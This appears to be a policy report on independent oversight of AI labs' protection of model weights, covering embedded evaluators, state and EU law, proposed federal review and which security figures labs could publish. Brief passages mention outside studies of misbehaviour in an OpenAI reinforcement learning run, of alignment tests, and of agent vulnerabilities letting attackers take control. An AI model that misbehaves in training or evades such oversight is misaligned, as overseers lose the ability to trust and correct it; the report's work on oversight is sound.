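| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent publication, subject to redactions and possible delays |
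| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

These subjects do not include the security of model weights. An assessor with access to source code and unreleased models might notice a weakness in the company's defences, but looking for one is not part of the job.

Two of the assessors have published detailed terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. They may not publish anything they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. A similar rule could matter a great deal in a security review, where an engineer might be the only person willing to mention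 that a control is routinely switched off.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and it is taking no payment. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management can see what the public version omits.

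Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz welcomes the project and the choice of assessors but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

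The restrictions can protect security as well as shield companies from criticism, since every outsider with access is another person a foreign service might recruit. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies' main worry in negotiations was that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, despite having publicly endorsed editorial independence. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company considers most valuable can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. A company could therefore have both security and commercial reasons to redact the same passage in a report on weight security, and readers would need to know which it had used.

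### Government bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. It concentrates on dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and publishes some of its results. It also looks for flaws in products, and in 2025 it found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

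OpenAI lists offensive cybersecurity among the subjects of outside testing for GPT-5. These tests measure whether the model could help someone attack other computers, not how well its own weights are protected. A model could do badly on such a test while its weights were stored on a poorly defended server.

Intelligence agencies are better placed to judge the threat from foreign states, because they may know which companies those states are targeting and how. The NSA's AI Security Center, created in 2023, publishes general advice on protecting AI systems. There is no public evidence that the NSA or any other agency has done a classified assessment of whether a particular AI company could protect its weights from a foreign state. Agencies may have done so without disclosing it, or may have privately warned companies about specific attacks. The surveillance oversight board has no counterpart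 with access to classified information that could tell the public whether this work is happening.

### What California and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. They may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

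The act does not set a minimum level of protection or require an outside audit, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company is following its framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A false public claim about the security of model weights therefore carries some legal risk, though the state would first have to discover that the claim was false.

The act's rules on incidents leave a larger gap. Companies must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the definition includes theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and used it only for research, the company would probably not have to report the theft. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined information about them, beginning in 2027.

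The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure they run on. Companies that have signed the code of practice must explain their security measures to the EU's AI Office and report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties for these models since August 2026. The public gets much less information than the regulators, because signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may also leave out anything that would weaken their security.

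Investors may sometimes have a stronger right to information than the public. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, unless the Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Reuters notes that the leading AI companies may soon sell shares to the public. If they do, they could have to disclose a major theft of weights in a stock-market filing, even if nobody was hurt.

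### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law that would go further. Companies would have to assess security risks, alignment and monitoring each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the government could block a release or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate and worked as described. If their remit included controls on access to model weights, outsiders would for the first time have a legal duty to test the kind of claim that Anthropic made in 2025.

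Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the proposals on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, but doubts that a domestic slowdown would make the risks very small without an international agreement. Westover, who like Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects more fundamentally to any system that lets companies proceed once they have made a convincing case for safety. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make such a case for a dangerous model, and that commercial pressure would turn the reviews into a formality. This objection is weaker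 for the security of model weights, because testers can at least try to break in and see how far they get.

The proposal would also require public disclosure of serious incidents "attributed to that model". That wording fits a model that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon, but it fits theft poorly, because the failure would be in the company's defences. Unless a final law named theft, a company could argue that it had no duty to tell the public if a foreign state stole its most advanced model.

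## Could an oversight board with access to secrets vouch for AI labs' security?

A board like the one that examined the phone-records program could probably tell the public something useful about an AI lab's defences. But it would need legal powers over private companies and staff who can break into computer systems, and Congress gave the surveillance board little of either. Nobody has run such a board for AI labs, so any claim about how one would perform is inferred from experience with surveillance and other industries.

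### What a lab reviewer would have to judge

In 2014 the board was able to judge largely from documents whether a government program was legal and whether it worked. A reviewer of an AI lab would have to predict whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the model weights, and would rely mainly on attempts to steal them.

How much a failed attempt proves depends on who made it. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a lab's defences are too weak to stop a state. If they are too weak, a team as good as the state's own would get through 80 per cent of the time, and an ordinary commercial team 10 per cent. If the defences are strong enough, neither team gets in. When the better team fails, the chance that the defences are too weak falls from 50 per cent to

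(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 per cent.

When the commercial team fails, it falls only to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 per cent.

These percentages are hypothetical, but they show why a report that nobody got in is worth little unless it also describes who tried.

The surveillance board could not have run such tests. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* reports that the board had 25 staff at the end of 2023, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. RAND puts the cost of a single routine operation by a leading state agency at up to $10 million. The board also worked slowly. Since its creation, it had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-ups. A lab can change suppliers or open a new data centre within months, and an old verdict may then no longer hold.

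The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, tests private defences by staging mock armed attacks on US nuclear power plants, normally at least once every three years. It sends Congress a secret and a public account of the results. For years the mock attackers came from a company that guarded many of the plants, which is a mistake to avoid. A separate RAND study examined seven US security regimes, including nuclear security, which work by enforcing common standards. A lab reviewer would need a standard too, and RAND's five levels are the obvious starting point.

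### A right to enter private companies

The board could check the government's success stories for itself because it has the right to see any relevant file in the executive branch. It has no such right over companies and depends on the Attorney General to subpoena them. A reviewer of AI labs would need the power to inspect systems and logs, interview engineers and run tests without a lab's permission. A Just Security article suggests similar powers for an overseer of the government's own AI, including access to training data, testing processes and models.

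Companies, unlike federal agencies, have rights against government searches. The Supreme Court has held that a business must normally have a chance to challenge an inspection demand before it is penalized for refusing, and a lab could use the delay to fix or hide problems. Congress could require rulings on such challenges within days, or make access a condition of government contracts. That condition would matter to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. A lab could still avoid it by giving up government work.

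Outsiders currently have to negotiate for access to AI labs. When Anthropic and OpenAI offered access to evaluators, outside experts replied with a letter of conditions backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The companies still choose who carries out the reviews, which concerns experts, Reuters reports. A reviewer has a reason to limit requests if asking for too much could mean losing access.

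### Clearances and neutrality

Clearances let the surveillance board's members read secret court opinions. A lab reviewer would need a clearance mainly to learn what intelligence agencies know about the attackers. But the executive branch decides who gets a clearance, and the Supreme Court gave it very wide discretion in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A president could therefore block a reviewer's access to classified information without dismissing the reviewer.

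Reuters reports that two precautions are under discussion to stop evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Lab employees would watch the evaluators work, and no evaluator could work inside two labs at once. Either precaution would probably weaken a security review. An engineer is less likely to admit a weakness while a colleague listens, and a reviewer who sees only one lab cannot tell whether its defences are unusually poor. It would be better to keep reviewers on the company's premises and give them no means of copying the weights, since they can learn how the defences work without a copy of the model.

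Neutral members may be harder to find for an AI lab board than for the surveillance board. The surveillance board limits how many members can belong to one party, but that rule would help less in AI, where people suspect bias for other reasons. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Other critics would distrust a former lab employee or an NSA veteran. A lab board might therefore need a mix of these backgrounds, as well as a balance between parties.

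### Public reports with secret annexes

The statute reproduced in PocketLaw's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* requires the surveillance board's regular reports to be unclassified as far as possible, "with a classified annex where necessary". Separating public from secret material worked well for the 2014 report on Section 702, but less well in 2026, when outsiders could not tell which questions the longer secret version settled.

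The annex to a lab report would hold two kinds of secrets, protected by different laws. Agencies could classify what they know about foreign attackers, which would prevent much of the lab's own staff from reading it. The lab's designs would usually be trade secrets. A federal employee who reveals trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the government may owe compensation if it publishes trade secrets it had promised to protect. A company that hands over data knowing the government may publish it has no claim to that compensation. Congress could therefore list in advance the conclusions every public report must contain.

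Critics could fairly object that the public would have to take the reviewer's word for a bare conclusion, as it had to for the surveillance board's account of eight of the twelve phone-records cases. Readers would have more protection if people outside the board, such as members of Congress, could read the annex and were free to say that the public version was misleading. A lab board could also copy the surveillance board's practice of showing agencies the facts in a draft but not the conclusions, so that labs could correct errors without bargaining over the conclusions.

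### Dissenters and attackers

Dissents in 2014 and 2023 let outsiders hear from people who had read the same secret files as the majority and disagreed. Reviewers of lab security would often disagree too, because they would be making forecasts. If three of five thought a lab could stop a criminal group and two did not, readers would learn more from that split than from a compromise all five could sign. If a lab objected that a dissent would show thieves where to look, the dissenters could put their reasons in the annex and publish only their conclusion. That conclusion would not have to reveal more than Anthropic did in 2025, when it excluded attacks by determined states from its security claims.

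The surveillance court's outside advocates changed at least one important rule, but they can address only the issues that the court gives them. Their nearest equivalent at a lab would be the team that tries to steal the weights. That team should choose its own targets, because the lab could otherwise steer testers away from its weakest point.

A successful team would create a risk by producing a guide to stealing from the lab. But any lab that tests itself seriously already has such a document, so the main change would be that someone outside the company also read it. A lab board could appoint another advocate to argue against redactions, a role nobody has when agencies redact a surveillance opinion.

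### The government's conflicting interests

The government may be a lab's customer, protector and regulator at once. A department that depends on a lab's model has a reason to play down weaknesses in that lab's security. An agency that helped design the lab's defences would be judging its own work if it assessed them. The NSA also uses undisclosed software flaws for spying, so it might hesitate to warn a lab about one.

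There are already signs of trouble at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The government has also kept some of its own rules secret. A June 2026 executive order told an NSA-led group to draft a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In September, more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). If the public cannot read the rules, an assurance that a lab follows them means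 very little. Senators made much the same complaint about Section 215 before 2013.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a US AI regulator, advises against placing the regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, partly because their rules on U.S. persons, which also cover companies, would make it hard to work with the labs. A separate body could still borrow the NSA's experts for test attacks, as long as it wrote the verdict itself.

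### Published proposals

Several proposals that build on the surveillance board concern the government's own use of AI. In 2021 a national commission recommended strengthening the board's oversight of this use, according to *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021). Just Security went further and proposed an AI oversight authority with full-time members, a committee of outside technical experts and a duty to seek declassification of its reports. The authority could obtain subpoenas for companies that supply AI to the agencies, but it would oversee the agencies rather than the companies.

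Proposals aimed at the labs borrow more from auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whole companies, including their information security, and defines assurance levels for what auditors can and cannot conclude from each audit. It also calls for credible oversight of the auditors. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would have developers file confidential reports with the federal government every quarter, and within four business days of a material change. Those reports would cover the automation of AI research, but the same schedule could work for security.

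Combining the two approaches would suit a small board. It could inspect the private auditors, repeat some of their tests and publish its disagreements with them. The board would still need more than one technologist, but not a permanent team for every lab.

### If a president removes the members

In 2025 a judge ruled for two dismissed members of the surveillance board, writing that making members removable at will would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The danger is smaller for a lab reviewer because it mainly examines a private company. But it is still serious if a report criticises an agency's efforts to protect a lab, or if the president favours that lab.

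The traditional remedy is a fixed term that a president cannot cut short without cause. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, that protection may be hardest to give to the kind of board that labs need. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's view that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". A board that could compel labs to give it access would probably meet that description, so the president could remove its members at will. An advisory board has a better case for protection, though not a secure one. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices exercise no executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

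Congress therefore seems to face a trade-off between giving a board power over labs and protecting its members from dismissal. It could split the work between a regulator under the president's control, which would compel the labs to give access, and an advisory board, which would judge the evidence and publish its conclusions. But the president could still obstruct the board by telling the regulator not to act.

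The Congressional Research Service also lists quorum rules and supermajority votes among the ways Congress could limit a president's control of an agency. These rules make it harder for an agency to act, which helps when the fear is that it will do too much, but they also help a president who wants to silence a watchdog. For a lab board, Congress should probably let any remaining member publish with the staff's help. The surveillance board's 2024 policy similarly allowed it to keep issuing reports, although the policy could not replace the missing dissenters.

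The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, is another possible home for this oversight. Brewminate's *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Expanding* points out that the GAO's place in the legislative branch helps it hold executive agencies to account. Its head serves a fifteen-year term that the president cannot cut short. But Congress can remove the head, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an official it can remove. The GAO could investigate and report on a lab if Congress widened its access to private companies, but, like the surveillance board, it could not order the lab to change anything.

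Each of these reviewers would depend on somebody, which is the best argument for having more than one.

| Reviewer | Who could stop its work | What it would probably lack |
|---|---|---|
| Board appointed by the president | The president | Secure terms |
| GAO | Congress | Power to order changes |
| Auditor hired by the lab | The lab | Independence from its client |
| California or EU regulator | Its own lawmakers | US intelligence about attackers |

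More reviewers also mean more people whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Two reviewers could limit that risk by sharing one inspection and one set of test attacks, then writing separate conclusions.

### If officials miss the deadline

Officials have kept the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion secret past its 180-day limit. There is no penalty for missing the limit, which runs from the start of a review that officials begin themselves. A law on lab reports could set a limit that runs from a date officials do not control, such as the day the test attacks end.

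It should also allow less time, because findings about computer defences go out of date quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if it remains unfixed. A lab could reasonably object that some weaknesses, such as those in its chips, take far longer to repair. The reviewer could still meet the deadline by publishing its conclusion without describing the flaw.

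If publication were the default, anyone who wanted a delay would have to justify it. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all government records on the assassination of President Kennedy by October 2017, unless the president certified that particular records had to stay secret. Trump and Biden held some back for years after the deadline, but they had to do so openly, and thousands of others were released. Congress would struggle to remove the president's exception for classified material, since presidents claim constitutional authority over such material. Congress has more freedom over company secrets, as long as it tells the companies in advance what it will publish.

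A penalty would work best when the lab causes the delay. For example, the lab could lose the right to sell the model to the government until the report appeared. The same penalty would be dangerous when officials cause the delay, because an administration could punish a lab it disliked by withholding a favourable report.

Courts are a slow remedy. According to the complaint Rijo describes, ODNI agreed to fast-track EPIC's request for the March opinion but did not answer two emails about its progress. Even a judge's order may not get records processed on time. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that Judge Boasberg, who once sat on the surveillance court, gave the FBI until 10 April to process 28 pages of records about Section 702 violations, and that the bureau missed the deadline.

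The Freedom of Information Act would help even less with labs, because it does not apply to private companies and lets agencies withhold trade secrets. Congress would have to create a separate right to sue for an overdue report. Judges would probably enforce that right more firmly than they do in surveillance cases, where they usually defer to officials about what would harm national security. They often decide whether a company's trade secret claim is genuine, after hearing lawyers on both sides.

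## Which findings and figures about AI lab security could be published regularly?

An AI lab could publish with little risk how much of its system outsiders have tested, when and how they tested it, and what access the lab refused them. Figures on unfixed flaws would be more useful to thieves and easier for the lab to manipulate. Labs should also disclose any theft they confirm, but a record of no thefts is weak evidence of good security.

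Governments already publish comparable figures. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, reports to parliament each year on the cyber defences of government bodies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes how many mock attacks on nuclear plants exposed a failure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 called for public summaries of security findings, repairs and key audit figures, but did not define them.

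| Figure | What the public learns | What a thief learns | How a lab could improve it without better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of systems tested | How much outsiders have checked | Little, unless the report names untested systems | Leave weak systems out of the total |
| Date and type of tests | How recent and demanding the checks were | Which attacks nobody has tried | Choose easy tests or warn staff |
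| Security level reached | Which attackers the lab can probably stop | Roughly how much effort a theft would take | Assess only the best-defended systems |
| Serious findings opened and closed | Whether the lab fixes what testers find | How many weaknesses remain | Split, merge or downgrade findings |
| Time to repair | How quickly the lab reacts | How long a new flaw stays usable | Close findings without checking the fix |
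| Confirmed thefts | That the defences failed | Whether the lab has noticed | Monitor less, or demand near-certainty before confirming |
| Access refused to assessors | What nobody outside could check | Which systems the lab guards most closely | Discourage requests so that it refuses none |

### Tests and refused access

The share of systems tested depends on which systems are counted. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes a British scheme in which 35 government organisations assessed 72 of their critical IT systems. Independent reviewers checked 58 of these, or 81 per cent. But the scheme left out at least 228 outdated systems, because many of the recommended controls would not have applied to them. Including those systems lowers the share to at most 19 per cent. The organisations rated 63 of the outdated systems as high-risk.

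A lab could produce a similarly flattering figure by counting only its main store of model weights and ignoring research machines that hold copies. The figure should cover every system that holds the weights or controls access to them, and count only tests by outsiders. British departments used to rate their own defences, and the National Audit Office found that this gave the government a poor understanding of them.

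Pass rates from different kinds of test are hard to compare. In 2015, Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compared airport screeners, who had reportedly failed 95 per cent of tests with mock explosives or banned weapons, with nuclear plants, which had failed one of 23 mock attacks. The magazine acknowledged that the methods differed. Smuggling an object through a checkpoint is very different from assaulting a reactor, so the two rates don't show which guards were better.

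A lab's report should therefore state who designed each test attack, how long the testers had and what access they started with. The same details will soon matter for nuclear plants. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, NRC inspectors have been writing the attack scenarios with help from active-duty special-operations troops. After 2028, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that each plant runs itself. If results then improve, outsiders will not know whether that is because the plants are safer or because the exercises are easier.

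Describing the security tests in detail would show thieves which methods the testers hadn't tried. Publishing only broad categories of attack, such as "insider" or "supplier", would limit that risk, since a capable state would probably consider all of them anyway.

Refusals of access are also fairly safe to publish in broad categories. Transluce can already disclose which of its requests OpenAI turns down. But a count of refusals would miss requests that a lab never answered, and assessors might stop asking for things they expected the lab to refuse. The assessors should write this part of the report themselves and list any request the lab hasn't answered within a fixed number of days.

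### The security level reached

A lab could use RAND's five levels to sum up its defences in one number. The number should describe the weakest system that holds a copy of the weights, because a thief needs only one copy. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) similarly rates each government body on eight kinds of protection, such as software updates and backups, and uses the lowest rating as the body's overall level. For seven of the eight, at least 46 per cent of bodies reached Level 2, which the government requires of its departments, but only 22 per cent reached it on all eight.

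Even then, the level would be approximate. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes the recommended defences as "preliminary" benchmarks that only roughly achieve each level. A lab should publish the level together with the test that supports it.

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its protections could not stop a determined state. Thieves would gain little from a disclosure like that, but more from learning that a lab had unexpectedly fallen below its announced security level. The public also most needs to know about such a lapse, so the lab should get a short, fixed period to repair the problem or move the weights before the result is published.

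### A worked example of counting

The following lab and its figures are invented. Testers report 40 serious findings in a year, and the lab closes 34 of them within 90 days:

34 ÷ 40 = 85 per cent.

Twenty of the closed findings come from two mistakes, each repeated on ten servers. The lab decides to count each mistake once, so these twenty findings become two. The total falls by 18, and so does the number closed:

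(34 − 18) ÷ (40 − 18) = 16 ÷ 22 ≈ 73 per cent.

The lab's security is the same in both cases. A lab that wanted a better figure could do the reverse and split two easily fixed findings into twenty. It could also downgrade three of the six unclosed findings from "serious" to "moderate", which would raise the original rate to 34 out of 37, or 92 per cent.

The number of serious findings still open after 90 days is six under both ways of counting, so it is a better figure than the percentage. The lab could still lower it by downgrading or merging open findings.

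To prevent these tricks, the report would need fixed definitions of a single finding, a serious finding and a closed finding. The definition of "serious" matters because severity ratings alone can hide a failed exercise. Eight of the NRC's mock attacks between 2018 and 2025 ended with a plant failing to carry out its defence plan effectively, yet the regulator rated all of the resulting findings "Green", its label for very low significance. For closed findings, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which summarises simulated cyberattacks on British financial firms, advises firms to check that a fix works in practice as well as installing it. A lab should count a finding as closed only after someone has repeated the attack and failed.

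The lab would also have to log every change. If it merged, split or downgraded a finding, it would keep the original entry and record the date and reason. The public report could then give the number of such changes without describing the flaws.

An outside auditor should compare this log with the testers' own reports, since a lab could leave a finding out. The auditor should also look for activity that the lab's systems never recorded. For example, the FBI's participants filter left no log, so checking the bureau's recorded searches could not have shown how often agents used it.

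Finally, the lab should restate past figures when the rules change. The share of Australian government bodies at Level 2 fell from 25 per cent in 2023 to 15 per cent in 2024, mainly because ASD had tightened the requirements. TechRepublic's *Australian Government Agencies Failing to Keep Up With Cyber Security Change* reported that the share for multi-factor login fell from 54 to 23 per cent. ASD had stopped accepting some weaker methods, such as security questions, so most of the agencies that dropped out had probably not weakened their logins.

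A lab that feared a similar headline might avoid raising its standards. It could reduce that fear by publishing one year's results under both the old and new rules. ODNI also revises its surveillance statistics when audits change an earlier count, and a lab should do the same.

These rules would make the counting consistent, but the number of findings would still depend on how hard the testers looked. The NRC recorded 64 security findings in 2025, 48 per cent fewer than in 2024. It also carried out fewer inspections, 162 instead of 180, partly because of a government shutdown, but this explains little of the fall, since findings per inspection dropped by about 42 per cent. The NRC attributes the fall to large reductions in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and also to a change in its approach to inspections. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of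 samples unless a plant was performing badly. The public figures don't show how much of the fall came from better security. A lab should therefore publish the amount of testing alongside the number of findings.

### What the figures predict

Time to repair has the best evidence of the seven figures. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies that linked organisations' defences to outcomes such as infected computers and insurance claims. The strongest predictor of these outcomes was the attack surface, meaning the systems and services that attackers can reach, followed by how quickly organisations installed security updates.

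Lists of security measures were much less informative. In a study of Microsoft accounts, multi-factor login reduced the risk of a break-in by 99 per cent. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven measures across whole organisations, multi-factor login had the weakest link to fewer claims. Organisations may have applied it unevenly, or Marsh's clients may have faced more capable attackers. The review concluded that how an organisation carries out a measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure. On that evidence, a few results on how well Anthropic's security controls worked would have been more informative than its 2025 announcement of more than 100 controls.

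This research has limits when applied to AI labs. Most of the studies show only correlations, and they favour what researchers can measure from outside. They also mainly cover ordinary break-ins, whereas a state may attack through a flaw that nobody else knows about. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that attackers in 2025 began using a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix was available. Quick repairs can't prevent those first attacks, so although a lab that repairs flaws slowly is probably careless, a lab that repairs them quickly may still be vulnerable to a state.

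The lab should publish the share of findings it repaired by a set deadline, not the average repair time. An average usually covers only completed repairs, so a lab could keep it low by never fixing the flaws that are hardest to repair.

Comparing labs with each other is more likely to mislead than following one lab over time. *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk by Woods and Böhme, shows that simple comparisons can make security spending or software updates appear to increase break-ins, probably because the companies attackers target most also spend the most on defence. Differences in size can also distort comparisons. Among web-hosting companies in one study, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 per cent. A large lab might therefore report more findings than a small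 one because it has more machines. Woods and Böhme found that security indicators did better when studies used several at once and allowed for how exposed and how heavily targeted each organisation was.

No study has enough cases to show which indicators predict the theft of model weights. There are only a few leading labs, and most successful thefts may never become public.

### What a count of thefts can show

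AI labs should be required to disclose confirmed thefts, because companies tend to keep the worst attacks secret. Eli Amir and two colleagues compared cyber-attacks that listed companies had disclosed with attacks that outsiders had exposed (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Share prices fell by 0.7 per cent in the month after a company's own disclosure, and by 3.6 per cent after an exposure. Investors may have been partly punishing the concealment, but the hidden attacks were also more severe on two other measures of damage.

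The researchers estimated that managers disclosed an attack once investors saw about a 40 per cent chance that one had happened. Stolen customer data can turn up for sale or lead to complaints, but investors would have little reason to suspect that a state had quietly copied a model. A voluntary count would therefore probably miss the thefts that matter most. Government bodies under-report too. Only 35 per cent of the Australian bodies in ASD's survey said they had reported to the agency at least half of the incidents they saw on their networks.

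Even an honest lab cannot count a theft it hasn't noticed. In Mandiant's 2025 cases of espionage and of North Koreans working undercover in IT jobs, intruders typically went undetected for 122 days. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52 per cent of all Mandiant's cases. These figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered. Kutscher describes a hidden program that gave intruders access for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so those that found the program after that could no longer see how the intruders had got in.

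Suppose that thieves copy a lab's weights three times in a year, and the lab has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each theft. The chance that it notices none is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent.

If worse monitoring cuts the chance of noticing each theft to 10 per cent, the chance of a clean record rises to

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 per cent.

A lab could make its security record look better by monitoring less, because it would detect fewer attacks. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains the general problem, which is that a successful attack proves a system is insecure, but no observation can prove it is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security tools to fishing nets, which always let some fish through. People can still fix each weakness they find, which is a good reason to publish what test attacks found.

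A lab that reports no thefts should also disclose how long it keeps its logs and how many simulated thefts its security team noticed. If the team caught only two out of ten, a clean record would not be very reassuring. That result would also help thieves, so the lab should improve its monitoring and repeat the test before publishing it. The lab should also publish the number of suspected thefts that remain unresolved after, say, six months, because it could otherwise keep its count of reported thefts at zero by never finishing an investigation.

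### Why totals hide less when there are few labs

Readers can learn almost nothing about any particular person from ODNI's 2025 total of 349,823 surveillance targets, because one more target would change it by only about 0.0003 per cent. ASD similarly combines results for up to 194 government bodies and withholds their names, because details about one of them could attract attackers. Attackers can still learn from its report that almost four in five bodies fall short of Level 2, but not which ones.

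Totals give much less protection to a handful of AI labs. If five labs reported five failed tests in total, a lab that had failed four of them would know that the other labs had only one failure between them. A total of zero would reveal every lab's result. Cryptographic methods can add up the labs' figures without showing anyone the individual ones, but they cannot prevent a lab from subtracting its own figure from the published total.

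The NRC has this problem with two facilities that handle highly enriched uranium, both of which it names. In 2025 it reported three violations at the two facilities, all involving access control. Readers can infer that at least one facility had trouble controlling access, and each facility can work out how many violations the other had. The harm is probably small, because the NRC withheld the details and gave all three violations its lowest severity rating.

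The Bank of England's 2025 report counts 469 successful tactics by mock attackers across 13 assessments, but gives no results for individual firms. It mostly describes common weaknesses, such as badly stored passwords and helpdesks that did not check callers' identities. Thieves learn little from this, since they would try these methods anyway. But readers cannot tell how many firms had each weakness or whether the sector improved. A similar report on AI labs would help them learn from each other's mistakes, but it would not let the public judge any one lab.

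It would be better to publish separate results for each lab and combine the figures for all the systems inside it. A thief who knows that a lab has six open findings across a thousand systems still has to locate the weaknesses.

Publishing counts in bands instead of exact numbers could hide a little more. The bands that companies use to report surveillance orders would be far too wide, since a lab with no open findings would look the same as one with 200. Narrower bands, such as none, 1–5, 6–20 and more than 20, would be more useful. But the invented lab could move from the 6–20 band to the 1–5 band by fixing only the easiest of its six open findings, and leave the other five open.

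Delaying publication works well for thefts, because an early announcement could warn intruders that the lab is watching them, and that risk ends once the lab has removed them. Delay is less useful for unfixed flaws. After six months, a count of them may describe systems that no longer exist, while a flaw in the lab's chips could still be there.

The best rule for details of individual flaws is to publish them after repair, once other labs with the same equipment have had a private warning. But a lab could then keep a flaw secret forever by not repairing it, so the report should always give the number of findings awaiting repair, in a band if necessary, and the age of the oldest. The invented lab would describe its 34 repaired findings in general terms, put the other six in the 6–20 band, and give the age of the oldest of those six, for example two years.
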